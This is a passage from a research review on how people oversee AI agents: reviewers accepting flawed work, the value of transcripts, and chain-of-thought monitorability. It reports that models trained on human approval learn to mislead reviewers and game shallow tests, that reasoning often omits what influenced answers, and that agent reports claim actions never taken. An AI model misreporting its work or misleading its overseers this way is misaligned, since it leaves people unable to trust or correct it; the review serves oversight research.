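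People who often gave agents long tasks were not detectably better at catching defects than people who seldom did. Less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident, so a manager could not have used their confidence to tell that their reviews needed a second look. An agent lets such people produce code they could not have written and cannot properly judge, as the developer who released a feature in Go did.

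Even people with advanced skills could not be relied on to catch most silent defects. The seven people in this group handed over about six of their 14 flawed solutions, though the group is too small to estimate the rate reliably.

### Taking part in the plan and the steps

In these studies, people mostly judged work the agent had already done. They might judge it better if they took part in it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and booking a flight. The agent first wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action. Some people could edit the plan, some could approve, correct or replace each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. Three of the six original plans were flawed.

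After seeing each plan, people said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. Among those who could not edit the plans, the published figures average about 87 percent trust for both correct and flawed plans, so by this measure they could not tell the two apart. The groups who could edit the plans were no better calibrated.

That result overstates how much people misplaced their trust, because a plan the researchers marked as flawed could still work. The agent completed the credit card payment correctly in 78 percent of runs without help, so people who trusted that plan were usually right.

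The currency exchange is a fairer test. The user wanted two transactions, one to buy euros and one to sell dollars. The plan put both in a single step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it made only one of the transactions. Every run ended with the wrong result unless someone edited the plan. Even so, 52 percent of people who took no part in either stage said they trusted the outcome, as did 56 percent of those who had gone through the run action by action. The second group could not add the missing transaction at that stage, but they could have said they did not trust the result. To do so, they had to notice that something was missing, which is also the kind of fault that Park's readers overlooked most.

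Taking part did sometimes improve the work itself:

- Editing the plan raised the success rate of the currency exchange from zero to between 10 and 13 percent.
- Correcting the actions raised the success rate of a trip booking from 6 to 23 percent, because people could replace an itinerary that did not match the request.
- Editing made all three of the correct plans worse on average. The success rate for setting an alarm fell from 95 percent when people took no part to 75 percent when they could edit the plan.

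Across all six errands, these effects largely cancelled out. People who took part also reported more mental effort and less confidence. Lower confidence would help if it were concentrated on the flawed runs, but He and colleagues found that people's trust matched the results no better. Those with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at matching their trust to the results, with a correlation of about −0.2. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, now several generations old, and its rigid rule of one action per step caused some of the errors. A current agent would fail in other ways, which people might find easier or harder to see.

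For *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four arrangements, which varied in how much users delegated and how closely they stayed involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the arrangements built around a plan, but when such an action did appear on the screen, users' success in dealing with it did not improve as much. Interviews and observations suggested that having the controls was not enough, and that people stepped in when they recognised that a moment needed their judgement. A guessed ticket price or a missing transaction does not obviously call for judgement, so reviewers can miss it.

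Both experiments give some reason to involve people in planning, where they can prevent errors, but little reason to expect that this will make them better judges of the finished run. He's results also show that people can spoil a good plan.

### No comparison with reviewers who had no log

None of these studies included a group that judged the same work without the record. All of Grunde-McLaughlin's users could read the log. Dissanayake's participants all had the code, the checks and the agent's replies, and their tasks were too short to produce a long log. He et al. varied what people could change but showed every group the plan and the run. The studies therefore show that people can miss faults even when they have a record, but not that the record causes the misses.

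Users who saw only the final figure for the aquarium might have noticed the guessed price even less often, or they might have looked up the prices themselves because they had no list of sensible steps to reassure them.

Some indirect evidence suggests that seeing only the output makes reviewing harder. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, describes a study by Wang and Wang in which people guided a coding agent but reviewed only the visible output of its programs. The agent never fully completed a task. The bugs were in the code's logic and internal state, and people could not tell the agent what to fix because many different faults can produce the same visible result. However, the study had no group that saw more than the output, and it measured whether people could help repair the work, which is harder than deciding whether to reject it.

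The experiments on reasoning traces do compare reviewers who see a trace with reviewers who don't, but only for single answers, and their results conflict. We can't assume these results apply to a long run, where a reviewer may never reach the line that matters. A direct test would give some reviewers only the result of each run and others the result with the log, then compare how much correct and flawed work each group accepts. Both groups would need the same amount of time, because reading a log takes time that a reviewer could spend testing the result.

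## Why reviewers accept flawed work that comes with a plausible record

A record can lead a reviewer to approve flawed work in several ways. The reviewer may be satisfied that any reason was given, find a detailed story convincing, or think they understand the work because the record is easy to read. Reading the record may take up time the reviewer would have spent examining the work itself, or checking may take more effort than it seems worth. Developers may also have unintentionally trained the agent to write what people approve of. Most of the evidence comes from tasks much simpler than reviewing an agent's run.

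### Any reason at all

The best-known evidence comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which experimenters asked 120 people at a university photocopier to let them go first. They gave some people no reason, told others they were in a rush, and gave the rest the empty reason "because I have to make copies". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as big if the experimenter had more.

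| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people often agree out of habit when a request has the usual form, and consider the reason only when agreeing takes effort. If so, reviewers are at risk of accepting flawed work out of habit, because clicking "accept" takes almost no effort even when a great deal depends on it.

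The data are limited, however. Each of those two groups had 15 members, so the gap between 60 and 93 percent is a difference of five people. Gelman, a statistician, recalculated the results in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) and found them too noisy to support any firm conclusion. The contrast between small and big favours, on which the theory rests, is 33 percentage points with a standard error of 19. Folkes's partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), did not reproduce the original result. People were less willing to help someone who said "I don't want to wait" than someone who felt sick, so they were evidently listening to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one usually drawn from their experiment.

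*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested whether empty explanations affect people's trust in software. Thirty people used an app to plan meals for a fictional mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody chose it in the group that saw no explanations, but four out of ten people did in each of the groups that saw real or empty ones. Trust ratings were about equal in the two groups with explanations, and mostly higher than in the group without.

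The difference between four out of ten and none could still be due to chance. The explanation was also that, according to an algorithm, the recommended meal would give people better results than the alternatives. The mother had said she would put up with salad if avoiding it affected her result too much, so the prospect of better results gave people a relevant reason to choose it, whether or not they cared about the algorithm.

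Other experiments with empty or weak explanations point in different directions:

- In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), empty explanations satisfied people about as much as useful ones, although people who got the useful ones scored higher on puzzles. But the empty explanations were not significantly more satisfying than none.
- Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.
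- Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to guess which Eurovision songs had won. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave a bogus explanation than when it gave none.
- One of the earlier studies that *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews found that empty explanations increased trust only when people believed a human had written them.

Merely being given a reason is therefore unlikely to explain much of why reviewers accept flawed work. A team can test for this effect by giving some reviewers a placebo record that is as long and tidy as the real one but contains nothing specific to the task. If these reviewers accept as much flawed work as those given the real record, the real record's content isn't what persuades reviewers.

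### Detail that makes a story convincing

In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment about Linda, an invented woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. More than eight in ten people thought it likelier that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any two claims A and B:

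P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A) ≤ P(A)

Tversky and Kahneman argued that the extra detail made the description fit Linda better, and people judged the fit instead of the probability. Later experiments found fewer such errors when people estimated how many women out of a hundred would match each description.

A final report, like the longer description of Linda, is correct only if all of its claims are true. If it makes 12 independent claims and each is 98 percent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.98¹², or about 78 percent. A thirteenth claim would lower that chance, though it might well make the report more convincing.

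An action log is different because its entries can be evidence. A recorded pass on a test should make a reviewer more confident if correct work usually passes that test and flawed work usually fails it. Reviewers go wrong when they are reassured by details that would look the same whether the work was correct or flawed. In the charity's log, the backup copy shows that the agent was careful with the file, but it isn't evidence that the agent deleted the right donors.

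In a 2008 study, Deena Weisberg and colleagues showed people sound and circular explanations of psychological findings, with or without an irrelevant remark about the brain. The remark made circular explanations more satisfying to lay readers and neuroscience students, but not to experts. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found the effect again in 2015. Expert reviewers may therefore have some protection against irrelevant detail, at least in their own field.

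People also tend to rate longer explanations higher. *Explainable agency* (2024) describes earlier research that found this, and in which people preferred more detail even when they considered it causally irrelevant. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), people also gave higher ratings to longer explanations of what a self-driving car had done. But other participants had written those explanations, and the more careful writers probably wrote longer and better ones, so length itself may not have raised the ratings. Explanations of what would have had to be different for the car to act otherwise were the longest on average but got the lowest ratings.

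None of these studies measured whether people accepted flawed work. All but the Linda study measured how good an explanation seemed. A team could test whether detail is harming a particular review by adding true but irrelevant lines, such as file sizes and software versions, to some copies of the same records. If reviewers accept the work more often when they see the padded copies, the padding is influencing them.

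### The feeling of having understood

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported in 2002 that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, an error they called the illusion of explanatory depth. People rated their understanding, wrote out step by step how the device worked, then rated themselves again. The second ratings were lower because writing the explanation exposed gaps that people had not known about. The illusion was stronger for how devices work than for facts or the plots of films.

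Their experiments concerned what people already thought they knew, not a text they had just read, so they don't directly show that a fluent record creates the same illusion in a reviewer. The experiment by Kim and colleagues with the fictitious model Theta gives some support for that idea. When Theta explained its answers, people rated the wrong ones about as well justified as the right ones, with averages of 5.51 and 5.52 on a scale from 1 to 7. The share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer fell from 65 percent without an explanation to 28 percent with one.

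In Palod and colleagues' study, readers accepted most wrong answers when they found the reasoning helpful. Participants in Fernandes and colleagues' study overestimated their own scores more when they had enjoyed using the AI. People probably also find reasoning more convincing when they agree with its conclusion, since Park and colleagues found that they criticised it more readily when they disagreed.

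Rozenblit and Keil's method can be used to test whether reviewers understand the work. Before approving the donor list, the charity's reviewer could close the transcript and explain what the script does with a donor who has no email address. A reviewer who felt confident but cannot answer has followed the transcript without understanding how the script works.

### Reading the explanation instead of the work

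In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) recorded where people look when software explains its advice. Sixteen hospital staff, twelve of them ward managers or their assistants, wore eye-tracking glasses while reviewing suggested changes to a shift schedule. Each person judged six suggestions with short explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without.

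| Average per person | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the advice | 28 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Time looking at rule violations | 11 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Time looking at the schedule | 124 seconds | 104 seconds |
| Suggestions accepted (of 6) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

People spent about 162 seconds in total in both conditions. When they had explanations to read, they spent less time on the schedule, which was the only place where they could see whether a suggestion made sense. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations replaced independent checking and served mainly as reassurance.

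That claim goes further than the data support. Explanations add text to one part of the screen, so people were bound to look there more. The shift was statistically reliable as a share of viewing time but not in seconds, and people still spent about two thirds of their time on the schedule. If the explanations had reassured people, acceptance or confidence should have risen, and neither did. The experiment didn't separate good suggestions from bad ones, so it can't show whether people with explanations accepted more bad ones. It is good evidence that an explanation draws attention away from the work, but not that this causes errors.

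Kim and colleagues also found a hint that people check sources less when an answer comes with an explanation. When Theta gave links to its sources, people opened at least one in 28 percent of cases without an explanation and about 24 percent with one, though the difference could be due to chance. Few people checked in either condition, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link.

Software that displays transcripts can record whether reviewers open the finished file and how long they spend in it. If reviewers given longer transcripts spend less time in the file and accept more flaws, they are relying on the transcript instead of checking the work.

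### The cost of checking

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened a link spent 2.1 minutes on the question, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who did not. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link were right 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the others, though this may be partly because more careful people were more likely to click. But everyone earned the same $3.75, so they made no extra money by spending longer on checking.

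In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people accept wrong answers so often because checking takes effort. On their account, overreliance is a choice in which people weigh that effort against what they stand to gain, not an unavoidable bias. In five studies, they asked 731 people which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was right about 80 percent of the time. In some conditions it also showed its path, which always went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

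| What the researchers changed | Acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Marked the path on an easy or medium maze | No clear change |
| Marked the path on a hard maze | Lower |
| Gave the path in words ("left, up, right") | No clear change |
| Marked everything past the wall in blue, on a hard maze | None, among 15 people |
| Paid 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each right answer | Lower |

The marked path and the written path contained the same information, but only the marked path reduced errors, because people could follow it by eye instead of having to translate written directions into moves. The easy maze took so little effort to solve that the path didn't save any.

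In the last study, people chose between working with a path for less pay and working without one for more. They gave up about 19 more credits, out of a possible 100, to get the marked path than to get the written one. So people's preferences matched what helped them when those preferences cost them money, though ratings of helpfulness often don't.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the broader claim that explanations improve decisions only if they let people verify the AI's answer. It lists 29 results from published experiments. Fok and Weld judge that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did not outperform both in 21 of the other 24. It did in the remaining three, but people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

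The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results had been published. They also measured joint performance rather than acceptance of flawed work. Their thought experiment is more useful to a designer. If an AI says which of three exits is nearest, showing the path to that exit does not help much, because a reader would also need to see the paths to the other two. The charity's log has the same defect. It shows that no email address appears twice, but the charity also needs to know that every donor is still on the list, and a reviewer would have to see the deleted rows to check that.

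### A rule for when to check

The cost account can be written as a rule. A check is worth doing when:

chance of a flaw × chance of catching it × loss > cost of checking

Suppose that 10 percent of an agent's work is flawed, that a check catches 60 percent of the flaws, and that a flaw takes an hour to fix once the reviewer has accepted it. The check then saves an average of 0.10 × 0.6 × 60 = 3.6 minutes, so a sensible reviewer would do it if it took two minutes but not if it took five.

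Reviewers don't know the true chance of a flaw, so they act on an impression of it, and the record shapes that impression.

| | Perceived chance of a flaw | Chance of catching it | Expected saving | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow check | 10% | 60% | 3.6 min | 5 min | Skip |
| Quick check | 10% | 60% | 3.6 min | 2 min | Check |
| Quick check after a persuasive record | 3% | 60% | 1.1 min | 2 min | Skip |
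| Slow check with a format that exposes flaws | 10% | 90% | 5.4 min | 5 min | Check |

A persuasive record can therefore lead a reviewer to skip even the quick check. If 10 percent of the work is still flawed, the check would save an average of 3.6 minutes and take 2, so skipping it loses the reviewer an average of 1.6 minutes each time. The reviewer is right to skip it if work with such a record really is flawed only 3 percent of the time. A good format changes the other terms of the rule. It might make the slow check quick by placing the deleted rows next to the report, or make a flaw easier to recognise during the check.

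Reviewers can easily overlook how likely a check is to catch a flaw. Repeating the agent's search for duplicate addresses takes a minute but cannot find the missing donors, so it has no value however likely that flaw is. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, most of the programmers who missed silent defects did check something, but nothing specific to the task. Making those checks quicker would not have helped them.

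The reviewer may also not be the one who bears the loss. If the charity pays an outside contractor to review the list, the contractor loses little when donors are missing, so by the rule the contractor will check less than the charity would want. The 50-cent bonus in the maze study suggests that giving reviewers a larger stake in avoiding errors helps.

People do not all follow the rule closely. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some checked every answer and others checked none, and whether they checked depended more on existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, than on the particular answer. This fits the rule if people start with very different ideas of how often chatbots are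 wrong. But it means a better record may not change the habits of a reviewer who never checks.

The easiest explanation to test in a real review is that reviewers miss flaws because checking takes too much effort. A team can make the decisive check available in one click for half of the tasks, then compare how many flaws reviewers catch in each half. If they catch no more with the one-click check, effort was not the reason they missed flaws.

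### Agents trained on human approval

The last cause is how developers trained the model that wrote the record, whereas the earlier causes concern the reader. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. If raters miss certain errors, training can favour answers that contain them.

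*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Thirty-five experienced close readers judged each version's answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes per answer. Ten students judged each version's programs, with ten minutes per program, and could run the programs and write their own tests. For the reading questions, the researchers tried two kinds of training, one based on general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on ratings of answers to similar questions.

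| Task and training | Change in approval of all outputs | Acceptance of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Reading, ratings for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 18.3 points higher after |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. Acceptance of wrong outputs was measured only on questions that both versions got wrong, so a harder mix of questions does not explain the rise. With the task-specific training, people misjudged 58.5 percent of the answers, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing between the two options, even though they earned twice as much for a correct judgement.

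The trained models learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers and to argue for them consistently. In programming, they wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. They learned this because training reinforced whatever scored well. Nobody had set out to produce it, and the models needed no intention to deceive.

In the programming experiment, the researchers did not have enough human ratings of code to train on, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They had noticed that people mostly relied on a few simple tests. The result shows what happens when training rewards a shallow check that reviewers also use, rather than the reviewers' ratings. It may be the more relevant result today, because developers now train agents heavily on tasks that software can mark. An agent trained to pass tests may learn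 to satisfy the check that its reviewer trusts most.

The models in the experiment were small and are now several generations old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current agents. But later models have also been trained on human approval. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made it excessively flattering. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had likely contributed. The problem was flattery rather than hidden errors, but users' approval had again rewarded something other than quality.

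A company that suspects this cause could take equally flawed work from an agent before and after a round of training and show it to reviewers in the same display. If reviewers accept more of the flaws in the later work, the problem is how the agent now writes, and a new layout alone is unlikely to fix it.

### What each cause predicts

The causes leave different marks on the two acceptance rates:

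| Cause | Acceptance of correct work | Acceptance of flawed work | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reason, added detail or a feeling of understanding | Higher | Higher | Little change |
| Reading instead of checking | Little change | Higher | Lower |
| A record that makes checking cheaper | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Training on approval | Little change or higher | Higher | Lower |

Only easier checking predicts better detection of flaws. Kim and colleagues tested explanations and sources on the same questions, so the two can be compared. The last column is calculated from their published rates.

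| Added to the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +0.15 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +0.10 |

The negative values mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. The explanation had the effect that the persuasive causes predict, and it changed d′ by less than the margin of error of about 0.3. Sources had the effect that easier checking predicts, and they raised d′ by more than that margin. People opened a source in only about a quarter of cases, so part of the gain may have come from the mere presence of links. But accuracy on wrong answers improved more among those who opened one.

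The same record can make people more willing to accept any work and also make errors easier to find. Together, these effects would sharply raise acceptance of correct work but cancel out for flawed work, leaving its acceptance unchanged. Palod and colleagues found this pattern for the full reasoning trace. Their experiment was too small to confirm it, but if it holds, a designer could keep the part of a trace that helps people check the work and remove the part that only reassures them.

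## How much a clean transcript proves

A careful reviewer who reads a whole transcript will often find nothing wrong. This is usually only weak evidence that the work is sound, because many flawed runs also produce clean-looking transcripts. The evidence is even weaker if the transcript is inaccurate.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose an agent gets 10 percent of its work wrong. Reviewers find no fault in the records of 95 percent of its sound runs and 80 percent of its flawed ones. In 1,000 runs, that gives:

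| | Clean record | Visible fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed runs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound runs | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Total | 935 | 65 | 1,000 |

Of the 935 clean records, 80 belong to flawed runs, so a clean record lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10 to 8.6 percent. A visible fault raises the chance to about 31 percent, since 20 of the 65 records with one belong to flawed runs.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

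odds of a flaw after reading = odds before × (share of flawed runs with such a record ÷ share of sound runs with such a record)

The odds that the work is flawed start at 1 to 9. A clean transcript barely lowers them, multiplying them by 0.84 (0.80 ÷ 0.95), while a visible fault multiplies them by 4 (0.20 ÷ 0.05).

On these figures, a transcript is much more useful for finding faults than for showing that work is sound. But a visible fault is a reason to check the work more closely before rejecting it, because 45 of the 65 suspicious records belong to sound runs. A reviewer who closely checked only those 65 would miss 80 of the 100 flawed runs.

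These rates are invented, and the result depends most on the 80 percent of flawed runs in which reviewers notice no fault. If reviewers noticed a fault in 60 percent of flawed runs instead of 20 percent, a clean record would lower the chance of a flaw to 4.5 percent. But the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment handed over 61 percent of silent defects, even though they could run the code.

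In the case of the charity's donor list, the reasoning summary, the log and the final report all look clean, but they rest on the same mistaken idea about email addresses. Once a reviewer has read one of them, the other two add almost no evidence that the work is sound. Reading all three would lower the chance of a flaw to 6.2 percent only if they were independent and each multiplied the odds of a flaw by 0.84.

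### Results the agent could not have written

A clean record is much stronger evidence of sound work when it contains a result that flawed work would rarely produce. Suppose a client has its own acceptance tests, which the agent cannot edit, and 95 percent of sound work passes them but only 10 percent of flawed work does. A recorded pass then lowers the chance of a flaw from 10 percent to 1.2 percent.

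The charity's log didn't show whether the list was missing donors, because the search for repeated addresses would pass either way. If the agent had compared the list with the charity's payment system, it would have found 6,169 separate donors in the system and only 5,828 on the list.

The result has to come from the tool itself, since an agent's description of it can be wrong. The restaurant cart, for example, held fewer items than the log listed. Kambhampati and colleagues likewise exclude tool calls and their results from their criticism of reasoning text, because these must have a meaning outside the model.

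However, a visible oddity that appears as often in sound runs as in flawed ones doesn't change the odds that a run is flawed. Straying from the announced plan seems to be one such oddity, since it did not predict whether developers later changed the agent's code.

### Whether the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer

All of this assumes that the record is true. Researchers usually test faithfulness, whether the stated reasoning matches what produced the answer, by adding a hint that points to a wrong answer. They then check whether the model chooses that answer and whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such hints could shift a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found the same problem in models trained to reason at length before answering.

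Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models on multiple-choice exam questions with a hint. The models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in 20.7 percent of trials under ordinary instructions to think step by step. The rate ranged from 2.0 percent for GPT-5.2 to 57.1 percent for Qwen3-235B, though Qwen3-235B had very few trials. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

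Mehta concludes that about 80 percent of such influences go unreported, but this count includes hints that had no influence. In one published example, a question about what GDP stands for has a tag marking a wrong option as verified. The model ignores the tag and answers correctly, and Mehta counts this as a failure to report.

In the published counts for the two main conditions that did not tell models to report hints, 3,008 of 3,819 responses failed to mention the hint. In 2,626 of those, the model had not chosen the hinted answer either. A fairer estimate is therefore the remaining 382 responses, or 10 percent of the total, in which a hint may have swayed the answer without being mentioned. The true figure could be lower, because a model might have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint. It could also be higher, because software counted phrases such as "note that" as mentions and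 nobody checked the results by hand.

Mehta also argues that models notice hints and choose not to report them, because in 99.4 percent of responses to a follow-up question, they said they had seen the hint. This is weak evidence, since the question suggested there was a hint. When told to look for hints, models reported them in 68.2 percent of questions that contained none. In a separate comparison, the same instruction lowered accuracy from 43.6 to 27.7 percent. Asking an agent to report what influenced it may therefore produce false reports and worse work.

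Other tests count only the cases in which the model gave the hinted answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) found much higher rates of faithful reasoning this way, 69.7 percent when a language model did the scoring and 82.6 percent with a method based partly on keywords. The two methods scored the same text and differed by 13 points, which is a reason to distrust any single figure for faithfulness.

The difference between a model's reasoning and its answer may matter more to a reviewer. One open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, acknowledged the hint in 93.0 percent of its reasoning traces and in none of its visible answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases from 12 models and found that the reasoning and the answer diverged in 55.4 percent of them, with rates for individual models ranging from 19.6 to 94.7 percent. In the models with the highest rates, the hint's influence was usually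 visible in the reasoning but not in the answer.

Reviewers often have only the less informative text. Only 11.5 percent of the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed contained any reasoning text, and the median length of that text was 40 characters.

### Right answers with invalid steps

A reviewer can also check whether the written steps lead to the answer, whatever happened inside the model. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on computer-generated maths problems. Software can check these traces line by line because the quantities each step should use are known. The researchers trained small models only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations, then gave them longer problems.

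| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (of 4,096) | 4,047 | 3,410 | 2,376 |
| Correct answers with an invalid trace | 20 (0.5%) | 256 (7.5%) | 750 (31.6%) |

At 23 operations, just over half of these invalid traces (384 of 750) had no error that a reader could find without going back to the problem. Their sentences parsed and their arithmetic was right, but in almost all of them a step used the wrong quantity. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would have passed 2,010 of the traces with correct answers, and 19 percent of those were invalid.

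Some of these faults are mild, because the checker rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even if its value happens to match the right one. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the experiment did not measure faithfulness. But the researchers had given the models no reason to conceal anything, and the traces still became less reliable as the problems moved beyond the training problems. A reviewer who has learned to trust an agent's reasoning on routine jobs should not assume that it is as sound on an unusual one.

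Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on traces taken from unrelated problems. It answered 82 percent of the problems in its training range correctly while writing traces about something else, but a model trained without traces got 88 percent right. Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence that a trace can help a model without being a derivation a person could follow. They scrambled the opening sentences of the training traces, and the resulting model did as well as the ordinary one on the longest problems (60 and 58 percent), although part of every trace was gibberish.

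Correct work, which a reviewer most wants to confirm, may also have the least readable reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step of a chain of thought affected the answer, then tested whether the text alone revealed which steps mattered. It did so reasonably well in incorrect responses but hardly at all in correct ones. (Levy and colleagues' graduates, who tried to judge which sentence had influenced another, did barely better than guessing.)

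### How far a report follows the plan instead of the log

An agent's closing report can be unfaithful in a simpler way, by describing what the agent meant to do. To measure this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan, the log and the report of each session to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running a command. They then calculated:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ length of plan

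repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] ÷ length of report

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Divergence is 0 when the log contains the whole plan in order. Repair is positive when the report fits the plan better than it fits the log.

For example, suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. One of the three planned steps is missing from the log, so divergence is 0.33. Both reported steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so repair is 0.5.

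Repair was positive in 38.7 percent of the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, and its median was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But repair rose with divergence (correlation 0.55), which is the evidence that reports drift back towards abandoned plans.

Part of that rise follows from the formulas. When the log contains the whole plan in order, any steps the report shares with the plan are also in the log, so repair cannot be positive. It can become positive only once the agent departs from its plan, so some rise could appear even if the plan had no particular influence on the report. But the formulas don't force repair to be positive after a departure, and in the sessions that strayed furthest from the plan, the reports did fit the plan better than the log. The drift may therefore be real, but the measurement is not a reliable guide to its size.

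Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim in a report. Of the 99 claims they checked by hand, the model accepted 37 that they rejected and rejected only seven that they accepted. They rejected, for example, a claim that the agent had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code), because the log showed only commands that inspected an automated test run and read files. The model's overall estimate that 35.3 percent of claims lacked support is therefore probably too low, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from it. A team that has an AI check its agents' reports could easily end up accepting unsupported claims in the same way.

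### The case for reading reasoning as a safety measure

Despite these problems, many safety researchers want to keep models' reasoning readable. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, propose monitoring this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They call this an imperfect and fragile opportunity.

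OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *An Alien Mind* that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad aims in its chain of thought if training rewards the result and leaves the chain of thought alone. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its first reasoning model from users partly to protect it from pressure to look acceptable. Korbak's talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025) adds that hard tasks force a model to reason in text. On this view, hint tests exaggerate the problem, because copying a suggested answer takes no reasoning.

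OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring a chain of thought as potentially "far more effective" than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) of Google DeepMind write that their team's work moved the field away from the belief that chains of thought are often unfaithful.

The opportunity to monitor models' chain of thought seems to be shrinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki writes that the company's ability to rely on this monitoring is "progressively diminishing" and gives three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing out their reasoning. The Frontier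 Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends monitoring as one layer of defence alongside other methods.

### The case against treating it as an explanation

Kambhampati and colleagues start from the same fact about training as Pachocki but draw a different lesson. If developers reward only the final answer, nothing requires the intermediate text to be correct. When DeepSeek's R1 model writes "aha", they argue, readers have no grounds to infer a sudden insight. The text also looks like human thought partly because DeepSeek gave R1 extra training to fix an earlier version's mixing of English and Chinese. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) likewise call stated reasoning neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability.

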